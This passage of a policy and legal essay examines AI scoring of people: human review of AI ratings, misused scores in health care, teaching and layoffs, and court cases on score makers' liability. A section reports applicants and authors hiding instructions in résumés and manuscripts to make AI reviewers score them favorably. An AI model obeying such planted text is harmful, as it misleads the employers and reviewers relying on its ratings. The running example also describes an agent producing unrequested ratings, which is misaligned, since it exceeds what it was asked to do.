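Telling people to be skeptical may not be enough. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants said that the AI's recommendations were poor. When the AI recommended only the non-white applicants for a high-status job, these participants were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to favor the white applicants than they were without recommendations. Hiring experience and familiarity with hiring AI made no clear difference either. An employer therefore can't tell whether its recruiters defer to the AI just by asking them, and it can't assume that experienced recruiters don't.

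Wilson and colleagues also tested a form of bias training. About half of the participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. Among those who took it first, the preference for Black applicants for high-status jobs was 13 points higher, with a similar increase for Hispanic applicants. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and for low-status jobs the preference for Asian applicants was about 13 points lower. Even if the effect is real, the test changed which groups people favored without clearly making them less dependent on the AI.

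Wilson and colleagues review earlier experiments in which explaining an AI's advice sometimes reduced overreliance, depending on the type of explanation. Explanations were more useful for difficult tasks. But a language model can produce a persuasive reason for any rating, so an explanation from the agent might increase deference. If the explanation pointed to specific lines in the application, the recruiter could at least check them.

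In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, showing people an algorithm's mistakes made them defer to it less, even though it performed better than they did. An employer that showed recruiters a few of the agent's worst ratings might likewise lead them to reject ratings that are better than their own. It would be more useful to show recruiters where the agent tends to make mistakes, such as underrating people who have changed careers. They could then check only those applicants' ratings.

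*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This could help an employer whose recruiters ignore validated ratings. But it could make things worse with the original fit column, because a recruiter who can add or subtract three points may feel responsible for the ranking and trust it more, although it is still mostly the agent's.

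### Measuring human review

More deference and less deference can both increase errors, so an employer needs to know how reviewers respond to right and wrong scores separately. Let e be the share of scores that are wrong, c the share of wrong scores that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right scores that the reviewer changes for the worse. If all errors are equally serious, review reduces the number of errors only when

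c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose the agent puts 100 of 1,000 applicants on the wrong side of the cut-off, and two recruiters reviewing the results each correct 30 of these mistakes. The first, who is skeptical of the agent, also overturns 10% of the 900 correct results, which adds 90 errors and brings the total to 160. The second overturns only 2% of the correct results, which adds 18 errors and brings the total to 88. The number of mistakes a recruiter catches therefore doesn't show whether the review reduced errors overall.

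The mammography results show that this condition is hard to meet. Very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion, and wrong 17.7% of the time after a right one. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than 28% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 50%. A qualified reviewer can therefore add more errors than they remove. These figures aren't enough to conclude that hospitals should remove the radiologist, because the rates would probably change with a system that made more or fewer mistakes, and missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

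An employer could run a similar test. If it keeps 200 expert-rated applications for checking the agent, it could mix these into the recruiters' normal work, put deliberately wrong ratings on 40 of them, and count how many of the wrong ratings the recruiters corrected. No current applicant would be affected. The recruiters should know that such tests happen, but not which applications are involved, because people who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual. With only 40 wrong ratings, a correction rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so comparing individual recruiters would require a larger test. That comparison might be worthwhile, because an average can hide the difference between a recruiter who overrides well and one who overrides almost at random.

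To measure how much the ratings influence recruiters, the employer could copy the Dane County trial. The agent would rate every applicant, but recruiters would see the ratings for only a random half. If recruiters' decisions matched the ratings 90% of the time with the ratings visible and 60% with them hidden, showing the ratings would have raised agreement by 30 percentage points. If the figures were 90% and 88%, recruiters would be making nearly the same decisions without seeing the ratings, and the employer might not need them.

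Either result would apply only to the conditions tested. A recruiter who corrects half of the wrong ratings at 50 applications a day may correct very few at 500. If an employer relied on human review to justify a scoring permission, the permission would need to limit the reviewers' workload, and the employer would need to repeat the test when the workload or the agent changed.

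## What happens when scores are used beyond their purpose

An employer can limit a recruiter's workload, but it has much less control over the recruiter's rating of a candidate's fit once other people have copies. Someone who has never seen the original report might use that rating to decide on a promotion or dismissal. Even if a score isn't passed on, people may later mistake it for a measure of a different quality or rely on it where it doesn't work, and the people it describes may learn how to raise it.

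The best-documented cases involve statistical models rather than agents, but they can still help show whether requiring permission to produce scores would have prevented harm. In some cases it wouldn't have, usually because the person using the score made the mistake.

### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex conditions, and use commercial software to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, with data on 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients. The hospital automatically put patients forward for extra help if their risk scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

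The software did not take race into account. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. In Messick's terms, access to care affected a score that people read as a measure of need.

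In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could use their own judgment about whom to enroll, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

The researchers then took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the white patients. The remedy was fairly simple once somebody had compared the scores with illness. When the developer and the researchers had the software predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

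Requiring permission to produce scores would probably have prevented this mistake, provided the reviewer asked what the score was supposed to mean. A reviewer who checked only predictive accuracy would have approved the software, because it did predict costs. The software might have deserved approval for another purpose, such as helping an insurer plan next year's budget. The wording of the permission would have mattered as much as the review, because permission for "risk prediction" would have covered both uses.

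### An alarm that worked elsewhere

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, an electronic health records company, gave hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score passes a cut-off. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

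*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical center and found an AUC of 0.63. With a cut-off in the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. It would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

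Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis rather than from a difference in patients. But results varied widely elsewhere too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. AERA, APA and NCME let users rely on evidence from other places only if the results there are consistent, and these results were not consistent.

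Epic has since changed the model substantially. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version gave each piece of patient information the same weight at every hospital. The second, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. This is a large improvement, but performance varied between institutions, and most of the many alerts staff received were still false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally, and says hospitals commonly install such tools without local testing.

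A national reviewer could reasonably have approved the first version of the sepsis model based on Epic's figures. Requiring permission would have prevented the problem only if each hospital had needed its own, with a local test. Even a small hospital could have run that test. Past records of 2,000 stays would include about 130 cases of sepsis at Michigan's rate, enough to estimate the share the model catches to within about eight percentage points. The hospital would have learned that the model was missing most cases.

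The second version strengthens the case for local permission because it learns from local data. Two hospitals that install it end up with different models under the same name, so good results at one are only indirect evidence of how well the other's works.

### Teacher ratings and dismissal

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher contributes to students' test scores. In a simple version, the model predicts each student's score from earlier results, and the teacher's rating is the average difference between actual and predicted scores. If a class of 25 was expected to average 70 and averages 73, the teacher gets +3. Suppose individual students typically land 15 points above or below their predictions for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The standard error of the class average is 15 / √25, or 3 points, so an average teacher would get +3 or better about one year in six.

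In its 2014 *Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment*, the American Statistical Association said that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in students' scores to teachers, and that the models typically measure correlation, not causation. It said every estimate should come with a measure of its precision, and warned that ranking teachers by value-added scores could make education worse.

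Teachers' value-added scores seem to contain useful information. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, found that students assigned to teachers with higher scores earned more as adults. A school district could therefore have good reason to study the scores, and even to use them to decide which struggling teachers to help, without having enough evidence to dismiss anyone.

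Houston's school district first used value-added scores to award bonuses. It later made them part of teachers' appraisals and set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers with ineffective ratings. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a method it kept secret, even from the district. Teachers sued, and their expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would have meant recalculating everyone else's.

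In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on one claim: that the district was threatening their jobs without giving them a fair way to check their value-added scores. The judge rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, because the US Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify and paying $237,000 toward the union's legal costs. No court had found that the scores were inaccurate, or that they were good enough to justify a dismissal.

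The district decided whom to dismiss, and a permission that covered only SAS's software would not have bound the district. But SAS produced new scores for Houston every year. If its permission had covered bonuses but not dismissals, SAS would have had to stop or produce new evidence once it knew the district was using the scores for dismissals. The district could still have used the scores it already had, unless the restriction also applied to users.

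### People who adapt to the scorer

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1979), the social scientist Donald Campbell argued that using a number for decisions puts pressure on people to corrupt it and distorts whatever it is supposed to monitor, which is now known as Campbell's law. Schools provide some of the best evidence. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious patterns in Chicago students' test results, such as sudden gains that disappeared the next year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating responded strongly to small changes in incentives.

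Adapting to an AI scorer takes less effort, because the person being scored can write instructions to it. In 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 research manuscripts, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give favorable reviews. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI. The hiring platform Greenhouse put the share of résumés containing such tricks at 1%. The two companies see different applicants and may count different things, so the true rate is uncertain, but even 1% would be ten applicants in the folder of 1,000.

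Applicants can also gain an advantage without trying to deceive anyone. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same language model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Someone who asks a popular chatbot to tidy up a résumé may get this advantage by accident.

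A validated rating can become much less predictive once applicants adapt to it. Suppose the fit rating has a correlation of 0.40 with job performance when the employer first tests it. Applicants then learn what the agent rewards, and some are much better at supplying it than others. If these differences double the variance of the ratings and are unrelated to job performance, the correlation falls to 0.40 × √(1/2), or about 0.28. Checking reliability wouldn't reveal the drop, because the agent could still give each résumé nearly the same rating every time. Rescoring the 200 old applications wouldn't reveal it either, because they date from before anyone adapted.

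Approval before use can't prevent this, because the evidence was sound when the employer collected it. This is another reason for a permission to expire, and each renewal would need data on recent applications and outcomes. Testers could find some weaknesses in advance by deliberately trying to manipulate the scores, as in the 2002 essay-scoring study, but applicants have more time and reason to look for them.

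The manuscripts are a harder case for supporters of separate authorization. Some conferences already prohibited reviewers from using AI, and one author defended the hidden text as a way to catch lazy reviewers who broke that rule. Even if a conference refused to authorize AI scoring, a reviewer could still get a score by pasting the manuscript into a personal chatbot, which needs no access to the conference's systems.

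### What a score loses on the way

An agent makes it easier to pass scores along because it can read a company's files and combine what it finds. Suppose the agent in the hiring example notes beside the career-changer's rating of 68 that a link to the applicant's portfolio failed to load and that the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The recruiter copies the ratings into a personnel system that has a field for the number but not for the note. The company hires the career-changer anyway.

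Eleven months later, a manager asks a second agent which recent hires may need closer supervision. The agent finds the career-changer's score of 68 in a field called "fit", sees that most of the company's hires scored higher, and describes the employee as a "below-average fit". The manager can't tell that the score was produced before the employee's first day, from an incomplete application, and with a wide margin of error. A third agent that reads the manager's files may find only the phrase. At each step someone shortened a record for a sensible reason, much as Nguyen's university did when it averaged grades and left out the professors' notes.

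Passing on a score can also make weak evidence look stronger. Suppose a low fit rating is three times as common among people who turn out to be poor workers as among good ones. If half of all new hires are poor workers, the odds that someone with a low rating is one of them are 3 to 1, or 75%. A supervisor then sees the rating and repeats it in a performance review. If the second agent sees only the two low numbers, it cannot tell that the supervisor added no information. It treats them as separate evidence, multiplies the odds by three twice, and arrives at 9 to 1, or 90%.

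Missing information can have a similar effect. An employee who completes 10 tasks a month but spends five months of the year on parental leave will finish 70 tasks that year, while a colleague who completes 8 a month all year will finish 96. Anyone who sees only the totals will wrongly conclude that the colleague works faster.

### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

A lawsuit against Meta concerns roughly this last problem. In April 2026, the company announced it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six employees who had received layoff notices sued on July 13. All had taken medical, parental or other protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability, as Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*.

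The plaintiffs allege that Meta used several AI systems to score, rank and select people for the layoffs. These allegedly included an AI assistant called Metamate, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and browser history. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes a further allegation that dashboards sorted employees into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI First" by how far they had adopted the company's AI tools. The plaintiffs say that people on leave could not accumulate many of these scores, and that Meta did not adjust for this. According to Ortutay and Olson, the plaintiffs also argue that the process disproportionately affected women, who take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

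Meta denies this and says that people made the decisions. In a sworn declaration, a Meta director listed the criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialized skills and the efficiency of reporting structures (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). The director stated that AI made none of the selection decisions and that Meta selected none of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability. Meta has also denied using employees' AI usage to choose people for layoffs or to review their performance (Wiessner, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*).

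The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, so they asked the court only to preserve their jobs in the meantime. On July 17, District Judge William Orrick denied them emergency relief. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but not that the plaintiffs were likely to win. They could not rebut Meta's account because, as he put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Black (2026) reports in *Wave of the Future* that Orrick said arbitration would have to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

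Orrick also found that arbitration could later compensate the plaintiffs for most of their losses, such as health insurance and unvested shares. But Meta sponsored the work visas of four plaintiffs, who would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* quotes Orrick's view that this harm was "more than mere 'speculation'". He ordered Meta to explain how it had selected those four.

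At a hearing on August 24, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order either, because the evidence so far did not show that they would probably succeed and their claims seemed better suited to arbitration. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions in arbitration. None of these rulings determines whether Meta used AI scores to choose whom to lay off.

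The two accounts may be closer than they look. One of Meta's criteria is past performance ratings, and the plaintiffs allege that AI tools helped produce performance rankings. If so, a manager could choose people by neutral written criteria without opening a dashboard and still act on an AI score built into a performance rating. This is only a possibility, and Meta's denial about AI usage rules out one version of it. *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a comment by the law firm Holland & Hart, says the lawsuit proves nothing yet but should make employers ask what their neutral metrics actually measure.

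If the plaintiffs are right, a scoring permission might have helped at two points. First, a reviewer who asked how the productivity scores treated people on leave could have found the problem before Meta used the scores. Second, a permission to score people's adoption of AI tools for a purpose such as planning training would not have covered choosing whom to dismiss, so software could have stopped a layoff agent from reading those scores. It could not have stopped a manager from acting on a colleague's low score they remembered seeing. If Meta is right, AI did not select people for dismissal, so a permission would have had no such selection to prevent.

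Requiring permission could also have produced evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information", and Wiessner reports that they publicly asked current and former employees to share what they knew. If Meta had needed permission for each kind of score and each use, an arbitrator could start from a list of the scores its systems produced and the uses it had approved. Such a list would also help an honest employer, because Meta currently has to answer the allegations largely with its own managers' statements.

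## Who the law holds responsible for a score

Companies that sell scores often defend themselves much as Meta does, by saying that they supply information and the customer decides. If courts fully accepted this defense, it would be hard to justify requiring makers to get permission to score, because that requirement assumes the law can regulate making a score separately from acting on one.

The European Union's highest court has rejected the argument as applied to some credit scores, and a federal judge in California has refused to dismiss a case on that basis. But the two courts used different tests, and neither test was designed for an employer whose own AI agent adds a column of ratings to a report.

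### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that collects data about consumers and sells scores that forecast whether they will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

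OQ complained to the state's data protection commissioner, who took no action, and then went to court. The German court asked how to apply Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, but it was less clear whether producing a score counted as a decision.

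The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender sends the refusal. The score in this case met that condition because, as the German court had found, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank could not provide it either, because lenders generally don't know how a credit agency calculates its scores.

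Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. This is close to requiring permission to score, since making certain scores is illegal unless one of these exceptions applies. But neither consent nor a contract shows that a score means what its users think. The exception for decisions authorized by law comes closer to requiring evidence, because the Court said that such a law must require the score maker to use appropriate statistical procedures and minimize errors.

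A German law already required the data behind a score to be "demonstrably relevant" to the forecast, according to a scientifically recognized method. But the law regulated only the use of scores, and the German court doubted that such a rule could authorize anyone to produce them.

### What the maker has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what a score maker must tell people, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer unable to pay. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so a complicated formula is not enough. Telling someone how different personal data would have changed the result may be sufficient. A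 company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The fit rating has no formula to explain, but the employer could change one fact in an application and have the agent rate it again on the same scale. Suppose the career-changer's rating rises from 68 to 75 when the employer adds a forklift certificate. If the rating's whole margin of error comes from differences between runs, the standard error of that 7-point change is about 9.5 points, so the change could easily be chance. Averaging 20 runs of each version would cut the standard error to about 2 points, and a 7-point difference would then be good evidence that the certificate affects the rating. The employer can run this test only if it has kept the instructions and still has access to the same model.

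### A status that depends on the buyer

Under the SCHUFA test, the legal position of a score's maker depends on how others later use the score. Suppose a credit agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below 90%, while the other treats the score as a minor factor. The agency has made a decision about the first bank's customers but not about the second's, although it did the same thing for both. Verfassungsblog points out that the agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each buyer will use the score. Buyers can also change their practices, and landlords and employers may use a score meant for lenders.

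It is also hard to tell how strongly a bank relies on a score. The German court judged this by how often banks refused applicants with low scores. But a bank might have refused many of the same people based on its own records, just as the Dane County judge's decisions matched about 70% of the recommendations the judge had not seen. Someone challenging a refusal could not run a randomized trial like the one in Dane County, so the frequency of refusals is probably the best evidence a court can expect.

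Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency's score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it. The agency would know its duties from the start, but it would have the same duties even for a score nobody relied on. The law could instead require the maker to specify a use and attach duties to that use, as the EU's AI Act does with a system's intended purpose. A maker could also limit the score's use in its contracts, for example by forbidding banks to refuse a loan on the score alone.

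### Reports on people in US law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 depends less on how strongly the user relies on a score. It covers reports on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. A report qualifies if someone uses it, or expects it to be used, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance or employment. The report need not be the main factor, and its maker's expectation that it will be used this way can be enough.

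The duties fall on "consumer reporting agencies", businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, usually for a fee, to supply reports to third parties. An agency may supply reports only for purposes the law permits and must take reasonable steps to check who its customers are and what they want the reports for. It must also follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and let people dispute mistakes. An employer that wants a report on an applicant must tell the applicant, get written authorization, and certify to the agency that it has done so. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy.

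The law already requires a kind of authorization before some scores reach an employer, but it comes from the applicant, who has no way to judge whether the score predicts job performance. The accuracy rule is more relevant to validation. A report that lists a criminal record the person doesn't have is inaccurate. It is less clear when a forecast such as "3 out of 5 for likelihood of success" is inaccurate, especially if the facts behind it are correct.

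A lawsuit filed on January 20, 2026 tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers AI ratings of job applicants. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to large employers. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that it scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. They say it uses the applications, the employer's information and outside sources such as social media profiles and location data. They also say that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants, and that applicants can't see the reports or correct them. They argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that each score is part of a consumer report.

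Eightfold replied that it makes software for employers' internal use. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarizes its argument that the FCRA does not cover software that analyzes information people provide for that purpose. In July, Eightfold added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, and that the law does not cover "every party or software that touches consumer information", as quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). By then, the case had moved to federal court. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

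Two disagreements matter most, and the first is about where the data comes from. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the FCRA, advised that the law could cover a company that used data from other customers or public sources to score workers for employers. Kistler and Bhaumik cite this guidance, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. They allege that Eightfold uses outside data, which would make it look more like a traditional background-check company. Eightfold denies this, but a judge considering a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the denial should matter less at this stage than Eightfold's reading of the law.

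The other disagreement is about who produces the report. Eightfold supplies reports to third parties if it evaluates applicants and delivers the results, but there may be no third party if the employer evaluates them with a tool it has licensed. An employer that calculates averages in a spreadsheet does not receive reports from the spreadsheet's maker. But Eightfold's model may contribute much more to the result than a spreadsheet does, because it allegedly contains information from more than a billion people's profiles.

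In 2015, a judge in the same federal district ruled for LinkedIn, which offered recruiters searches that named people who might have worked with an applicant. As the law firm Mintz (2015) explains, the judge held that the search results were not consumer reports, partly because LinkedIn had collected the information to help its members share it. That reasoning might help Eightfold with information that applicants submitted themselves. It would help less with the score, because LinkedIn's searches listed possible references and did not predict how well the applicant would do the job.

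### A vendor as the employer's legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday* is a discrimination case, so it raises a different question about the maker. Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating in employment, and it defines "employer" to include any agent of an employer. "Agent" here means a person or company acting on someone else's behalf, not an AI system. Such an agent can be liable even though it isn't the one hiring.

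Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He alleges that the tools discriminated on the basis of race, age and disability. Workday responded that anti-discrimination laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday reject applicants or advance them to an interview, which employers would traditionally do themselves. A company that takes over such a function can be a legal agent whether it uses people or software. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was also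 an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

Lin's reasoning resembles the SCHUFA judgment. At the hearing, she described a vendor that knowingly sells employers software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed nobody would be liable. Treating the vendor as a legal agent closes this gap.

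She also distinguished Workday's alleged role from applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If a program only removes applicants who lack a required license, the employer still controls the criterion. The vendor is more likely to be a legal agent if the program uses its own criteria to judge who is suitable, because it then does more of the employer's work. Vendors may therefore have a reason to let customers set the criteria. This could make responsibility clearer, but it could also shift blame to customers who don't understand the settings.

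In May 2025, the court let people aged 40 or over join a collective age claim, giving them until March 7, 2026 to opt in. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the court did so because Mobley had alleged a common policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, according to HR Dive.

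On June 22, 2026, Lin mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. Workday had argued that it could be liable under California's discrimination law only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin rejected this argument based on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, which made a company that carries out regulated activities for an employer directly liable for its own conduct. The law can apply even to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

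Lin also kept a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications, not traits such as race or disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday's November request to stop applicants from suing as a group appears to be the latest major step in the case. No court has yet decided whether its tools discriminated against anyone.

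Even if the plaintiffs win, vendors won't generally have to show that their scores are valid. The remaining federal claims are about disparate impact, which means that a practice excludes one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The employer may then have to show that the practice is related to the job. But software that rated applicants at random would exclude every group at about the same rate, so it would probably give nobody grounds for this kind of claim.

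### California's rule for employers

California put its newest duties on the score user in Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027. Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

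*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an automated decision system broadly enough to include AI that produces "a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist human decisions. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other relevant information or with the data behind the output. The employer must tell the employee that it used the system, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

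The law also helps with the problem of proof that the Meta plaintiffs faced. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But the penalty is only $500 per violation, and enforcement falls mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

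SB 947 doesn't restrict the use of scores in hiring. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that did, saying it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. An opponent of scoring permissions could make a similar objection. California's regulations against discrimination by automated systems, in force since October 2025, still apply to employers, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

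### When the employer's own agent makes the score

In the running example, no vendor sells a score, so the employer is responsible for both making and using the fit column. The gap in the SCHUFA case therefore largely disappears. Applicants know whom to ask, even if the employer has trouble answering.

If the employer were in the EU, making the column would count as "profiling", the GDPR's term for automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone. The employer would need a lawful basis and a specified purpose for it even if nobody looked at the ratings. Whether the stricter rules in Article 22 applied would depend on what the recruiter did. If the recruiter reads the top 50 summaries and interviews 20 people, a person has considered the applicant ranked fifth, but the applicant ranked 900th has been rejected on the rating alone. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that token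 human involvement does not exempt a decision from Article 22, so the same column could be an automated decision about the second applicant but not the first.

The employer might argue that it needed automation to fill the job. The authorities accept that this may be true of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications, but reading 1,000 short summaries takes about 17 hours, so the argument is weaker here. The employer would also have had to tell applicants in advance about any automated decisions, but it couldn't, because it didn't know the agent would make a rating. Requiring a scoring permission for the agent would help an employer comply with this existing duty, since someone would have to approve the rating before it reached the recruiter.

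In the United States, the FCRA probably would not apply, because the employer does not supply the ratings to third parties. The AI agent's provider could make a stronger version of Eightfold's argument, because it sells a general tool and may not expect anyone to use it to evaluate applicants. If Eightfold loses, employers might therefore replace specialized hiring software with a general-purpose agent. Applicants would then lose the right to see and dispute their scores, and the new scores might have less evidence behind them.

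Discrimination law would apply to the employer no matter who made the rating. The AI agent is not a legal agent, because it is not a person or company that anyone can sue. The company that provides it might be one, but the employer asked only for summaries, whereas Workday's website advertised that its product could advance candidates automatically. On the other hand, the AI agent invented its own criteria rather than applying the employer's "in a rote way". Lin's orders don't settle which of these facts matters more. The applicants would also have to find out that the column existed. Claims Journal reports that experts attribute the small number of lawsuits over hiring software partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it.

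SB 947 would not cover the recruiter's shortlist, but it could apply a year later if a manager relied mainly on the saved fit rating to dismiss the career-changer. A reviewer would then have to corroborate the decision, and could use personnel files and supervisors' evaluations to do so. If the supervisor had repeated the old rating in a performance review, the reviewer could end up corroborating the decision with the same rating the manager had relied on.

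## Rules that demand evidence before a score is used

Most privacy and discrimination laws take effect after someone has acted on a score, and often only if the person it describes finds out and complains. Some regulators ask for evidence before a score is used. The rules closest to a separate authorization for scoring are the EU's AI Act, guidance for US banks, federal guidelines on hiring tests, a New York City law, US rules on medical software and England's exam regulations. Most of them suit products with a fixed purpose, which an agent may not have.

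### The EU's AI Act

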